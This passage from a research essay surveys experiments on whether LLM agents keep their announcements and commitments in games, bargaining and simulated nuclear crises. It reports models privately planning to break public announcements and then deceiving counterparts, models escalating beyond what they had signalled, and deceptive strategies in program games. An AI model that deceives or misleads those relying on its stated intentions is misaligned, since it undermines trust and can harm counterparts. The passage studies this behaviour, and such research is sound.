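Other experiments test whether models do what they announce. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games of 10 rounds each. In every round, a model stated its intention privately, made a public announcement, and then acted. When models broke their word, they had usually already stated privately that they intended to. In the conditions with the most deception, this was true of more than 90% of cases. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another.

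Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding while others did not. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An AI that waits for its counterpart to announce a demand may therefore learn less than it thinks, unless something makes the announcement binding.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of rival powers in simulated nuclear crises. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%, but their signals did not bind them. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. A rival that predicted Claude's later behaviour from its early reliability could have been misled. These results show that models can reason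 about credibility, but not that they would choose to give up their freedom to act.

The best evidence on binding comes from *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). In a hold-up problem, a seller must pay to adapt a product before a buyer pays for it, and fears that the buyer will then insist on a lower price. Suppose adaptation costs 30, and the buyer values the product at 100 if it is adapted and at 20 if not. Giving the buyer an option to buy at 50 protects the seller, because the buyer will use it only if the seller has adapted the product. But if they can renegotiate, the buyer can hold out for a lower price once the seller has spent the 30.

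In the experiment, sellers invested only when the option ruled out renegotiation, and removing the instruction to maximize profit did not change any investment choice. The models' choices therefore reflected the value of a commitment that nobody can reopen. But the contract protected an investment, and neither agent had to decide whether to impose a demand before learning about the other.

Models can also use conditional commitments. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs that their opponents could read, and found cooperative, payoff-maximizing and deceptive strategies. According to *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), the CoopEval benchmark compared several ways of supporting cooperation in social dilemmas, and contracts and mediation were particularly effective among capable models. But social dilemmas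 are easier than bargaining in one respect, because the parties don't have to choose between deals that favour different sides.

A direct test could use the earlier mixture of counterparts, with conflict worth 0. Researchers would tell a model what share of counterparts are responsive and let it commit to 50, commit to 70, or wait. By the earlier calculation, a model that commits when the share is 20% is too hasty, and one that still waits when the share is 70% is delaying too long, which the Center on Long-Term Risk warns about. Researchers could then let the model rewrite its own instructions and run the test again, to see whether it keeps waiting as its default and which exceptions it adds.
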